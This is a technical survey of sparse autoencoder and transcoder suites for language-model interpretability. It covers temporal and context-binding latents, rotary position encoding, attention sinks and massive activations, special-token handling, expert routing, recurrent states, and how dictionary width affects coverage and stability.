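Standard SAEs contain some latents whose meaning depends on the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes "context-binding" latents, which track the main idea of the current passage and so represent different ideas in different passages. In pairs of latents with opposite directions, the active one often switches when the text moves to a new topic or entity. The evidence doesn't rule out that these latents represent a general property that is hard to describe. But strengthening them makes the model generate text about ideas from the current passage, which favours the binding explanation. If that explanation is right, no fixed label in a feature inventory could describe them.

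### Content spread over many tokens

The topic of a passage can leave a trace in the vector at nearly every token, so an SAE could in principle have a latent for genetics that stays active throughout a passage on genetics. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) joined an extract from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an extract from the Bhagavad Gita into one text. On this text, the strongest latents of a standard SAE changed at almost every token and barely showed where one source ended and the next began.

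Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to the training objective. It sums a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that the latents at different tokens are independent and that every token needs about the same number of them. Neither assumption fits the activations they measured. The estimated number of dimensions rose steadily through a text, and the vectors at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Chance explains only a minority of that 80%, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance of a random vector with as many dimensions as Gemma 2 2B's activations.

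The same continuity appears in individual latents. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a latent fires, the vectors at later tokens keep pointing partly in its direction. This effect fades more slowly in real documents than in texts made of unrelated sentences. Adding a latent's earlier activations to the SAE's output also reduced the reconstruction error at later tokens, but only if those activations came from the same document. Some of a standard SAE's error is therefore content that its latents had already captured a few tokens earlier.

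### Dictionaries that use the sequence

The smallest change keeps the SAE but alters its training. Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the latents for high-level content and add a term to the loss that rewards these latents for being similar at adjacent tokens and different across texts. The encoder still reads one token at a time. Simple classifiers predicted a text's subject much better from these latents than from those of standard SAEs, and recognised parts of speech almost as well. The topic was therefore present in single vectors, but the standard objective had not trained SAEs to extract it. In tests by Luo and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, this kind of SAE explained 70% of the variance, against 73% for a standard one, though a quarter of its latents never fired.

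Luo and colleagues' own design drops the assumption that a latent depends only on the current token. Each latent j has a state h, which carries over part of its previous value:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the ordinary activation at token t, and training sets λⱼ separately for each latent. With λ = 0.9, half of the state is gone after about 7 tokens, and with λ = 0.99, after about 69. Most latents were fast. The slowest ones tracked the subject of a text nearly as well as latents the researchers had picked using subject labels. The dictionary explained 73% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, the same as a standard SAE, although the dictionary's decoder can use more latents per token. The slow latents were harder to label, scoring 0.79 in an automated test compared with 0.89 for fast ones. The test relies on patterns in a latent's strongest activations, which suits latents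 that respond to particular words.

Lubana and colleagues go further with Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each vector into two parts. An attention layer trained for this purpose predicts as much of the vector as it can from earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE describes the rest. Only this second, "novel" part still has to be independent from token to token.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 73% of the variance in stories, 79% in web text and 75% in code, within one percentage point of the best standard SAE. The researchers also split the model's activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, and measured how similar the dictionaries' codes were to each on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 for the slow half. Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow half and 0.54 for the fast half. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was also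 much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. Standard SAE codes showed little similarity in either case.

One experiment came close to testing relations. The researchers placed words on a small graph and gave the model a list of the words visited on a 500-step random walk, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the text. The predictable part reproduced the layout of the graph, while the standard SAEs reproduced it only partially. Replacing the predictable code at the last token with that of another word changed the model's next prediction as expected for four of the nine words, and no other code allowed such edits.

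But the predictable part is not sparse, and it makes up about 80% of the reconstruction by size, so most of the vector is encoded without a short list of active latents to label. The method also worked best near the middle of a model. In a late layer of a Llama model, the novel part came to dominate during training, so the method in its current form might not work for a suite covering every layer.

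Two other designs replace the token with a longer span. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over a whole conversation turn and train an SAE on the averages. In one example, from a collection of recorded chats, a chatbot wrongly states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE has active latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles. The 128 latents of a standard SAE with the highest total activation over the turn concern digits and calculation but not the mistake. Der and colleagues chose such examples by hand for their contrast, so the examples don't show how often the two SAEs differ in this way.

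Their "nested" SAE gives better evidence about the cause. It is trained to reconstruct both single tokens and averages, and its error on single tokens is barely higher than a standard SAE's (0.167 versus 0.162, as a share of the vectors' squared length). It also produced latents for incorrect answers when it was applied to the same answer one token at a time, so the information was present at individual tokens, as it was for the topics in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments.

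In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on activations from one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text. One version reconstructs the average itself. In a random sample, 34.8% of its latents represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. It also detected 66% of the passages in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, even without telltale words such as "wait", while the token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. Another version predicts the average of the neighbouring passage, which favours content that the two passages share. Given one passage, it ranked the other passage from the same document among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, despite little overlap in wording, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level dictionary.

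However, averaging can't help with binding. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the vectors at "Alice", "France", "Bob" and "Thailand" sum to the four word vectors plus the four binding ID vectors. The sum would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, so an average over the passage preserves the topic but not who lives where.

### Does every relation end up in one vector?

One could reply that an ordinary dictionary should find every relation that matters. The model's prediction depends only on the final vector at the last token, so a relation that affects the prediction must change that vector, and a layer-complete suite covers every layer leading up to it.

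Models sometimes store a relation in a single vector. Feng and Steinhardt found an example in a 13-billion-parameter model that classified film reviews after reading a list of answer options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They replaced the activations at the end of each option with those from a text in which the letters were swapped. This almost completely reversed the model's answers, although the tokens at those positions were identical in both texts. The vector at the end of each option must therefore have contained its letter. The lexical mechanism may work similarly, if the vector at an item also identifies its partner.

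In the question about Alice, though, the vector at the last token may receive only the result. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that attention heads compare the binding IDs. If so, a head finds the country whose ID matches Alice's and copies it, and latents for "France" or "Paris" would fire at the last token. The same latents would fire for a plain question about the capital of France. The relation between Alice and France would have acted through an attention score, and the suites have no dictionaries for attention scores.

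Many relations also never affect a prediction. A text about ten people and their countries contains ten relations, but answering a question about one person's country requires only one. The model could have answered the same question about any of the other nine people, so a list of what it represents should include their relations too. But the model need not combine each of those people and their country in a single vector.

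Even when a single vector encodes a relation, an SAE may not learn a latent for it. With 1,000 names and 200 countries, there are 200,000 possible pairs, about twelve times the number of latents in the narrowest dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Each pair would be rare in the training data, so an SAE could lower its loss more by learning a latent for each name and each country. If the vector at one token then described both Alice's home and Bob's, the active latents would be "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand", regardless of who lived in which country.

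## Token position and the beginning-of-sequence token

An attention score depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. In most current models, distance affects the score after the model has computed the query and key from the residual stream, so no dictionary covers it. Most suites also skip the start of a text, including the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Many heads put most of their attention on this token when there is nothing to copy.

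### Rotary position encoding

Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by θ radians per position, the query at token i has turned by iθ and the key at token j by jθ. For a query and key that both start as (1, 0), the dot product after rotation is

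(cos iθ, sin iθ) · (cos jθ, sin jθ) = cos((i − j)θ)

so only the distance i − j matters. With θ = 0.1, the match is cos(0.1) = 0.995 at distance 1 and cos(1) = 0.540 at distance 10. The head rotates the vectors after multiplying them by W_Q and W_K, so this difference is not in any residual stream vector. A residual-stream SAE would receive the same two inputs at either distance. An attention SAE would receive only the resulting mixture of values.

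A head in Gemma 2 2B has 128 such pairs, each rotating at its own speed. The fastest turns by 1 radian per position and completes a circle in about six tokens. The slowest would need nearly 60,000 tokens. A head can use the fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring positions. The slow pairs hardly change over a page of text, so a head can use them to match content at almost any distance.

The weights can turn these rotations into a rule such as "attend to the previous token". Suppose that before rotation the key is always (1, 0) and the query always points 1 radian behind it. A component shared by all residual stream vectors can supply these constants. For a pair with θ = 1, the match is cos(distance − 1). This is 1 for the previous token, 0.54 for the current token and the one two places back, and −0.42 for the one three places back. The match rises again to 0.96 at distance 7, but pairs that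 rotate more slowly can lower the total score there. If the head adds up enough pairs with large enough query and key components, nearly all its attention goes one token back.

The first head in the induction circuit is of this kind. It finds the previous token using its weights and the positional rotation, and it does so the same way whichever latents are active. Anyone can count the tokens between two words and look up the rotation angles, but the rule is missing from a list of latents because it isn't a direction in the residual stream.

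Unlike models with rotary encoding, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding, so position is in the residual stream from the start and an SAE can learn latents for it. Findings about positional latents in GPT-2 may therefore not carry over to rotary models.

### Positional information in the residual stream

Some positional information also reaches the residual stream in rotary models, partly because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the tenth token gives BOS a weight of 0.1 and the hundredth gives it 0.01. If the value vector at BOS points in a direction that other tokens don't use, the size of that component in the head's output depends on the token's position, and later layers can use it.

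Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used regressions to predict a token's position in texts of up to 128 tokens from its residual stream vector halfway through the model. The predictions accounted for 92% to 97% of the variance in position in seven rotary models from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 families, and 99% in GPT-2.

A regression can combine thousands of coordinates to predict a token's position, but an SAE has to represent position with a few active latents. Position also changes gradually, so an SAE needs either latents that stay active over long stretches of text or separate latents for different ranges of positions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that some of the latents that fire on a large share of tokens track position. McDougall and colleagues penalised frequently active latents when they trained Gemma Scope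 2, so its SAEs may have to divide position among many rarer latents or leave some of it in the reconstruction error.

A dictionary can also capture order when it is part of a text's content. For example, Kissane and colleagues found latents for whether a name comes before or after "and". Such latents don't describe the distance that an attention head used to find the other word.

### Reconstruction error by position

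An SAE's accuracy depends on where in a text it is applied. Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction loss at each position for SAEs with about 131,000 latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, leaving out special tokens. The loss was close to zero at the start and rose quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the three sites differed:

- For the attention SAE, the loss kept rising but was almost flat after 100 tokens.
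- For the MLP SAE, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly.
- For the residual-stream SAE, it kept rising and levelled off more slowly than for the attention SAE.

Other layers, widths and models gave similar curves. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention contributes most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do much local processing that needs little context, such as recognising short phrases. The low loss at the start fits this explanation, because the vector at the second or third word of a text can contain little besides the words so far.

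The increase in the model's own loss also seemed slightly smaller at the first few tokens, especially for residual-stream SAEs, but it was too noisy for firm conclusions. An SAE may therefore perform better on the first words of a short prompt, and slightly worse late in a long document, than its average over 1,024-token texts suggests.

He et al. trained the Llama Scope SAEs on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested two of them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents had risen from 50 to 55. Performance had stopped getting worse by then, so the SAEs seem to tolerate positions they were never trained on. But Llama 3.1 accepts texts 16 times as long as the ones in this test.

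### Attention sinks and massive activations

Text given to Gemma and Llama models normally starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. This token has no meaning of its own, yet many attention heads give it most of their attention. A token that draws attention in this way is called an attention sink.

The softmax function helps explain why attention heads need a default token such as the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it can't give every token zero weight, but it can attend to a token whose value adds almost nothing to the output. Suppose BOS has a score of 6 and 99 other tokens have scores of 0. BOS then gets a weight of 0.80, and the head writes very little. If one of the other tokens matches the head's query and has a score of 10, that token gets 0.98. A weaker match with a score of 3 gets only 0.04, although it would get 0.17 if BOS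 were absent. The BOS score therefore acts as a threshold that a match has to exceed.

Several recent papers describe further uses of BOS:

- *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) sets out a two-layer transformer in which BOS keeps an induction head from relying too much on a few examples. Suppose BOS counts for as much in the softmax as two exact matches. After one match, the head puts a third of its attention on the match and the rest on BOS, which can supply a neutral guess. After eight matches, it puts 80% on the matches. Statisticians call this smoothing.
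- *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) reports that small transformers needed BOS to predict the first few tokens well. It attributes this to BOS's role as a sink and to the separate output that a head can attach to it.
- *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) looks at training. At BOS, a model can learn only how often each token begins a text, and the paper argues that this task interferes with the formation of the sink. It proposes dropping the task so that the position can serve purely as a place for unused attention.

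These explanations are compatible because a constant token can serve as both a threshold and a neutral guess. But the first two come from small or specially built models, so they show what a sink can do but not what any particular head in Gemma or Llama uses it for.

Sinks occur together with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the vectors at a few tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured the length of the BOS vector through the layers of Llama-3.2-3B. It was 1.1 at the embedding, 20 after the first layer and 594 by layer 5, where it stayed through layer 20. That is about 14 times the typical length at later tokens. The vector was identical in all eight prompts because BOS can attend only to itself, so the text after it cannot affect it.

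The vector's great length also keeps its direction steady. Each later layer adds little compared with a length of 594, so after normalisation the heads in many successive layers receive nearly the same input at BOS and can all learn queries that match it.

Delisle and Tan showed how much a model can depend on massive activations. In each model, they found the direction along which the activations in a middle layer vary most. In most models, massive activations make this direction account for over 90% of the variance. Removing the direction from the output of a single MLP near the start of Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's loss from 2.6 to 10.9, close to the 11.8 expected from guessing uniformly among the tokens in its vocabulary. Removing a random direction had no effect. Restoring the original component at the middle layer only lowered the loss to 10.8, so the damage had already happened in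 the layers between.

Image models have massive activations too. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, one direction accounted for 96% of the variance across image patches. In versions with extra "register" tokens, which can hold these values instead, the share fell to about 4%.

### How the suites treat special tokens

The four suites all leave out some or all of the affected tokens, though they choose them differently:

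- **Gemma Scope.** Lieberum and colleagues collected no activations from BOS tokens, end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens or padding. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, they placed chat markers around ordinary documents and also skipped the prefix that opens the user's turn. They explain that these tokens have much larger vectors and are the same in every document.
- **Gemma Scope 2.** McDougall and colleagues say that they largely kept the earlier training method and discuss in detail only what they changed. They don't mention a change for special tokens, so the new suite presumably leaves them out as well.
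- **Llama Scope.** He and colleagues placed a BOS token before every document, so that the model ran normally, but excluded the activations at the beginning and end tokens from training.
- **Qwen-Scope.** The developers filtered by size instead of by token. According to *Qwen-Scope*, they removed activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text.

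The reported quality scores for both Gemma suites also exclude special tokens. This makes the scores less misleading, because a few huge, easily predicted vectors can dominate an average. Delisle and Tan tested a published SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths. Its fraction of variance unexplained was 0.024 on 128-token texts and 0.119 on 2,049-token texts. Nearly all the difference came from how often the massive activations appeared in the sample. Outside the dominant direction, the error was 0.19 on the shorter texts and 0.18 on the longer ones.

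Masking special tokens doesn't always solve this problem. Delisle and Tan masked them when they tested Gemma Scope 2 on Gemma 3 1B, but one direction still accounted for about half the variance at some layers. A middle-layer SAE had an error of 0.12 overall and 0.27 outside that direction. For most of the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs they tested, the two errors differed by only a few per cent.

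Analysis tools also treat BOS specially. The interpretability library TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default, even for models trained without one. The code comments in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* explain that heads tend to use the first position as a "resting state". The circuit-tracer library uses TransformerLens by default. In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues switched a Spanish continuation to English by reversing the latents for Spanish at every position except BOS. A change at BOS could have disturbed every head that rests there. Their attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so the graphs don't explain why a head attends to BOS rather than to other tokens.

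### Using a dictionary where it was not trained

A dictionary never trained on massive activations can fail badly on them. Delisle and Tan ran a Qwen-Scope SAE from layer 7 of Qwen3-8B on all tokens and found a fraction of variance unexplained of 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the average vector. When they excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, about one per 128-token text, the figure fell to 0.24.

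They also trained their own SAEs with and without the largest activations. On the ordinary tokens of Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds had nearly equal errors, 0.172 and 0.174. But when the researchers replaced the vectors at every token with reconstructions, the model's loss was 3.77 with the SAE trained without the largest activations and 3.04 with the one trained on everything.

Anyone who inserts such a dictionary into a model therefore has to keep the original vectors at the excluded tokens. The loss figures developers report don't cover these tokens. A model that runs on the dictionary's reconstructions still depends on at least one vector per layer that the dictionary doesn't describe.

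### Does a constant token need latents?

There is a good case for leaving BOS out. If its vector at each layer is the same in every text, one recorded vector per layer describes it exactly, and a dictionary adds nothing. Gemma 2 2B would need 26 such vectors.

Training on BOS can also make a dictionary worse. Delisle and Tan found that, in three of the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents used about 63 of them to represent the dominant direction at tokens with massive activations. Several latents can combine to form one direction in infinitely many ways, so SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 latents of this kind fired almost only at BOS, and just 3% of them reappeared in another training run, which suggests that they reflect the randomness of training more than anything in the model.

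The following table shows how far the dominant direction behaves like a constant. The researchers first set its strength at every token to the overall average, which removes the massive activations. They then set its strength to the average for each token position, which restores the massive activations only if they are the same in every text.

| Model | Share of variance, all tokens | Share without first and special tokens | Original loss | Loss with overall average | Loss with average for each position |
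|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 15% | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, the average for each position worked almost as well as the original, so the large component is close to a constant. The average worked less well in Pythia and Qwen. In those models, the direction dominates even without the first token, so tokens inside the text also have massive activations, at positions that vary from text to text.

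The vectors at such tokens can contain information about everything that came before, so a single recorded constant can't replace them. Llama behaves similarly when run without BOS. The dominant direction then accounts for 98% of the variance, or 91% if the first token is excluded. Whether leaving out these activations is justified therefore depends on the model and on whether the user has added the BOS token it needs.

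Qwen3 models normally run without BOS, so the first token that Qwen-Scope often filters out is usually a word from the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector depends on that word alone, which limits what is lost by filtering it out. The fixed prefix in Gemma's chat format is equally predictable at the start of a conversation. But when the same marker starts a second turn, its vector can reflect the earlier exchange. Gemma Scope's instruction-tuned SAEs were trained only on single-turn texts, so their training data didn't include this case.

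### BOS and whether a head acts

BOS has the same key in every text, apart from the rotation for distance, but its effect can vary because the query differs from token to token. In the earlier example, a match with a score of 3 got a weight of 0.04 because BOS had a score of 6. If a latent at the current token lowers the BOS score to 0, the match's weight rises to 0.17. The latent has then made the head more active without changing the match's score.

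A table of query-key pairs built from the suites' latents would miss this effect. It would include the latent at the current token, but the suites have no latents trained to represent BOS to pair with it. QK attributions also list the reconstruction error, and most of the BOS vector could end up in that term. A researcher could then see that a latent interacts with an unexplained part of BOS, but not that this interaction keeps the head inactive.

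The missing half is easy to supply, because the BOS vector is known. Leaving normalisation and rotation aside, an active latent a at token i contributes

fₐ(xᵢ) · (dₐᵀ W_QK x_BOS) / √d

to the BOS score, where fₐ(xᵢ) is its activation, dₐ is its decoder direction and x_BOS is the recorded vector. The factor in brackets is a single number per latent and head. It would show which latents send a head to its resting place and which ones draw it away. With rotary encoding, the number also depends on how far the token is from the start of the text. For the narrowest dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, this makes 16,384 numbers per head at a given distance, compared with 268 million for all pairs of latents.

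Delisle and Tan's regressions suggest that the residual stream at the current token contains much of the information needed for such a calculation. In seven of eight models, the residual stream vector predicted 74% to 94% of the variation in attention to the sink. The dominant direction alone predicted at most 13%, so the signal lies mostly in the part of the vector that dictionaries are meant to describe. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the whole vector predicted only 19%. These regressions used every coordinate, so they don't show whether individual latents capture the signal.

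A recorded BOS vector isn't enough for models whose sinks change position. Delisle and Tan propose a bypass that lets an SAE cover every token. The bypass subtracts the dominant component from each vector, so the SAE trains only on the remainder, and then adds the component back to the reconstruction. This preserves the model's sinks, and the SAE no longer uses latents to represent them.

To test whether this made dictionaries more stable, they ranked latents by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of a standard SAE's 50 most important latents reappeared in another training run, compared with 73% to 99.5% with the bypass. The bypass also reduced the error outside the dominant direction by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by up to 5% in the other models. The Gemma 2 models had little room for improvement because at least 87% of their most important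 latents already reappeared without the bypass.

The bypass improves the description of everything except the sink. It passes the dominant component through as one unlabelled number per token, so a user can see that a token has a massive activation but not why the model produces it or which heads use it.

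## Layers, widths and reconstruction error

A suite that covers every layer often has only one or two dictionaries for a site in a given layer. The widest dictionaries, and those that span several layers, exist only for selected layers or small models. Every dictionary also fails to reproduce part of the activations it was trained on.

### How much the suites cover

In the table, layers count from 0, and "three sites" means the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

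| Suite and model | Dictionaries at every layer | Dictionaries at selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16k and 65k latents at three sites; one set of transcoders | Residual stream only: four more widths up to 524k at layer 12, and 1 million at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16k and 131k latents at three sites | Residual stream only: four more widths up to 524k at layer 20, and 1 million at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
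| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | Residual stream only: 131k at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma Scope 2, five sizes of Gemma 3 | 16k and 256k latents at three sites; transcoders of the same widths | Four layers per model: 64k SAEs and transcoders, 1 million latents for the residual stream only, and crosscoders |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 270M and 1B only | Cross-layer transcoders with 256k and 512k latents | None |
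| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 32k and 128k latents at three sites; transcoders of the same widths | None |
| Qwen-Scope, five dense models | Residual stream only: one width per model, from 32k to 80k | None |
| Qwen-Scope, two mixture-of-experts models | Residual stream only: 32k and 128k | None |

The largest gap is in Gemma 2 27B. Its 46 layers have three sites each, which makes 138 places for a dictionary, and Lieberum and colleagues covered three of them. McDougall and colleagues covered every layer of Gemma 3 27B, but only 4 of its 62 layers have the full range of widths. Only those four layers also have dictionaries trained from several random starting points, which researchers need to check whether a latent reappears when training is repeated.

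A dictionary of a given width also has fewer latents per residual stream dimension in a larger model. With 16,384 latents, it has about 26 per dimension in Gemma 3 270M but only three in Gemma 3 27B. In Qwen-Scope's mixture-of-experts models, the narrower dictionary has 50 active latents per token and the wider one has 100, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of width.

Many of the dictionaries were trained on base models, which have not yet had chat training. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for only three layers of a chat model, whereas Gemma Scope 2 has a chat version of every dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model dictionaries raised the loss of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B only slightly more than dictionaries trained on that version did, but reconstructed its activations less well. One explanation the researchers suggest is that chat training adds some features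 that base-model dictionaries lack but that have little effect on the next token.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained SAEs for all three sites in every layer of the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-8B, their suite covers only the residual stream at layers 0 to 8.

### Routing and recurrent state

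Some models in Qwen-Scope have parts that ordinary transformers lack. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. The router picks eight, and one further expert is always active. The router can pick eight experts out of 256 in about 400 trillion ways, and Qwen-Scope has no dictionary for the router's choice.

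The router scores each expert by multiplying the vector entering the MLP block by a weight matrix, then keeps the highest-scoring experts. Latents might therefore predict which experts it keeps. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this on two other open models in *RouterInterp*. For gpt-oss-20b, predictions based on SAE latents reached a macro-F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect, which was far better than predictions based on which tokens each expert usually receives.

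The researchers then had a language model describe each expert in words, and tested how well the descriptions predicted when the expert would be active. Descriptions based on latents scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for those based on tokens. Experts are hard to describe partly because they rarely have a single subject. Lasy and colleagues sorted latents into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 latents that best predicted an expert in gpt-oss-20b fell into 11.3 groups on average, while 20 random latents would fall into about 16.6.

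Dictionaries therefore contain much of the information used for routing, but small errors can alter the routing. If the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts score 2.00 and 1.98, an error of 0.03 in one score can change which of them processes the token.

The four Qwen3.5 models in Qwen-Scope also replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reports three recurrent layers for every attention layer, which makes 24 and 8 in the 9B model. These layers, called Gated DeltaNets, don't look back at earlier tokens. Each head keeps a matrix S, its state, and updates it at every token:

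Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are a key and a value, as in attention. The factor αₜ sets how much of the old state remains, and βₜ sets the strength of the update. The expression in brackets weakens whatever the state held under the same key, and the last term writes the new value. Later tokens read from the state with a query.

A residual-stream SAE receives only what a token has read from the state, not what the state holds for later use. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each of a layer's 16 heads has a state of 16,384 numbers. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained dictionaries of matrices with the same form as kₜvₜᵀ for these states, then replaced single updates with the strongest active entry. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this changed the model's predictions less than deleting the update did.

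That test is lenient because an entry only has to be better than nothing. In the head that Young studied most closely, only 316 of 2,048 entries were active on held-out text. When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start, under 1% of the entries reappeared. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the replacements did no better than chance. So a dictionary for recurrent states is possible, but nobody has yet produced a stable list of what those states contain.

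### What a wider dictionary adds

Even a very wide dictionary can lack latents for things the model can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the widest dictionary. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, because a latent that seldom fires reduces the total training loss very little.

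A wider dictionary can fill some of these gaps. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues looked at latents related to wars, pandemics and other harmful events in two dictionaries for the same layer. The wider dictionary had a latent that fired only on Brexit, and the closest match in the narrower one was a general latent for historical movements. This is a single example, but it shows that extra latents can capture something new.

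Reconstruction improves slowly as dictionaries get wider. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base with 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell in proportion to m^−0.16, where m is the number of latents per layer. Doubling the width removes about 11% of the remaining error. If the trend continued well beyond the widths they tested, halving the error would take about 76 times as many latents.

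Extra latents may also represent combinations of features the dictionary already has. Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent for "French" and one for "wine". A text about French wine activates both. A wider SAE can add a third latent for "French wine", whose direction is the sum of the other two. The reconstruction is the same, but the sparsity penalty is lower because only one latent is active. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that this incentive partly explains feature splitting, the division of latents in wider dictionaries described above.

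Absorption is a related problem. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, the dictionary can activate one latent instead of two by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short". The general latent then fires on other words that start with S but not on "short". Its label looks right, but the texts that activate it don't reveal the exception.

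In the Qwen3-1.7B suite from Alibaba, attention dictionaries with 65k latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than those with 16k latents and the same L0. He and colleagues suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes, though they didn't test for either. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that neither effect appeared in its transcoders under ordinary training.

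### Whether any width gives the right list

If an SAE recovered a model's real features, one width might produce a canonical list of them, which would be complete, unique and made of units that don't divide further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued against this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one, and some improved the reconstruction, so the narrow dictionary was incomplete. They also trained an SAE on the latent directions of another SAE and found that many latents divide into simpler parts. For example, a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

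The first result suggests a wider dictionary and the second a narrower one, so no width satisfies both. Treating the wide dictionary as a complete list of specific concepts and dividing them afterwards would also require the list to be stable when training is repeated, and experiments suggest that most of it isn't.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines pairs of transcoders trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. The two transcoders in each pair differ only in their random starting weights. The paper counts a latent as shared if the other transcoder has one with similar encoder and decoder directions (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both).

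| Latents per transcoder | Shared latents | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Expanding the dictionary from 256k to 1 million latents added only 1,600 shared latents. The total number of shared latents is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations count separately. At most widths, more than half of the shared latents closely matched a single neuron.

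An unshared latent may still be meaningful. Two transcoders could split the same general concept differently, and each set of specialised latents might describe the text correctly even though the test would count them all as unshared. In that case, however, the dictionary reflects an arbitrary choice between several valid sets. Less favourably, in a transcoder with 262k latents, those that didn't match a neuron had often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48.

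These results come from one layer and one type of transcoder, TopK. The researchers note that JumpReLU transcoders, the type used in Gemma Scope 2, have many shared latents that don't match neurons, and that they have not yet studied these latents.

### Features spread over several layers

If an early layer marks a text as French, the residual stream may still contain that information 20 layers later, and the SAE at each layer may learn its own latent for it. The narrowest residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have 425,984 latents in total. If every feature lasted for ten layers and had one latent in each, those latents would represent about 43,000 features.

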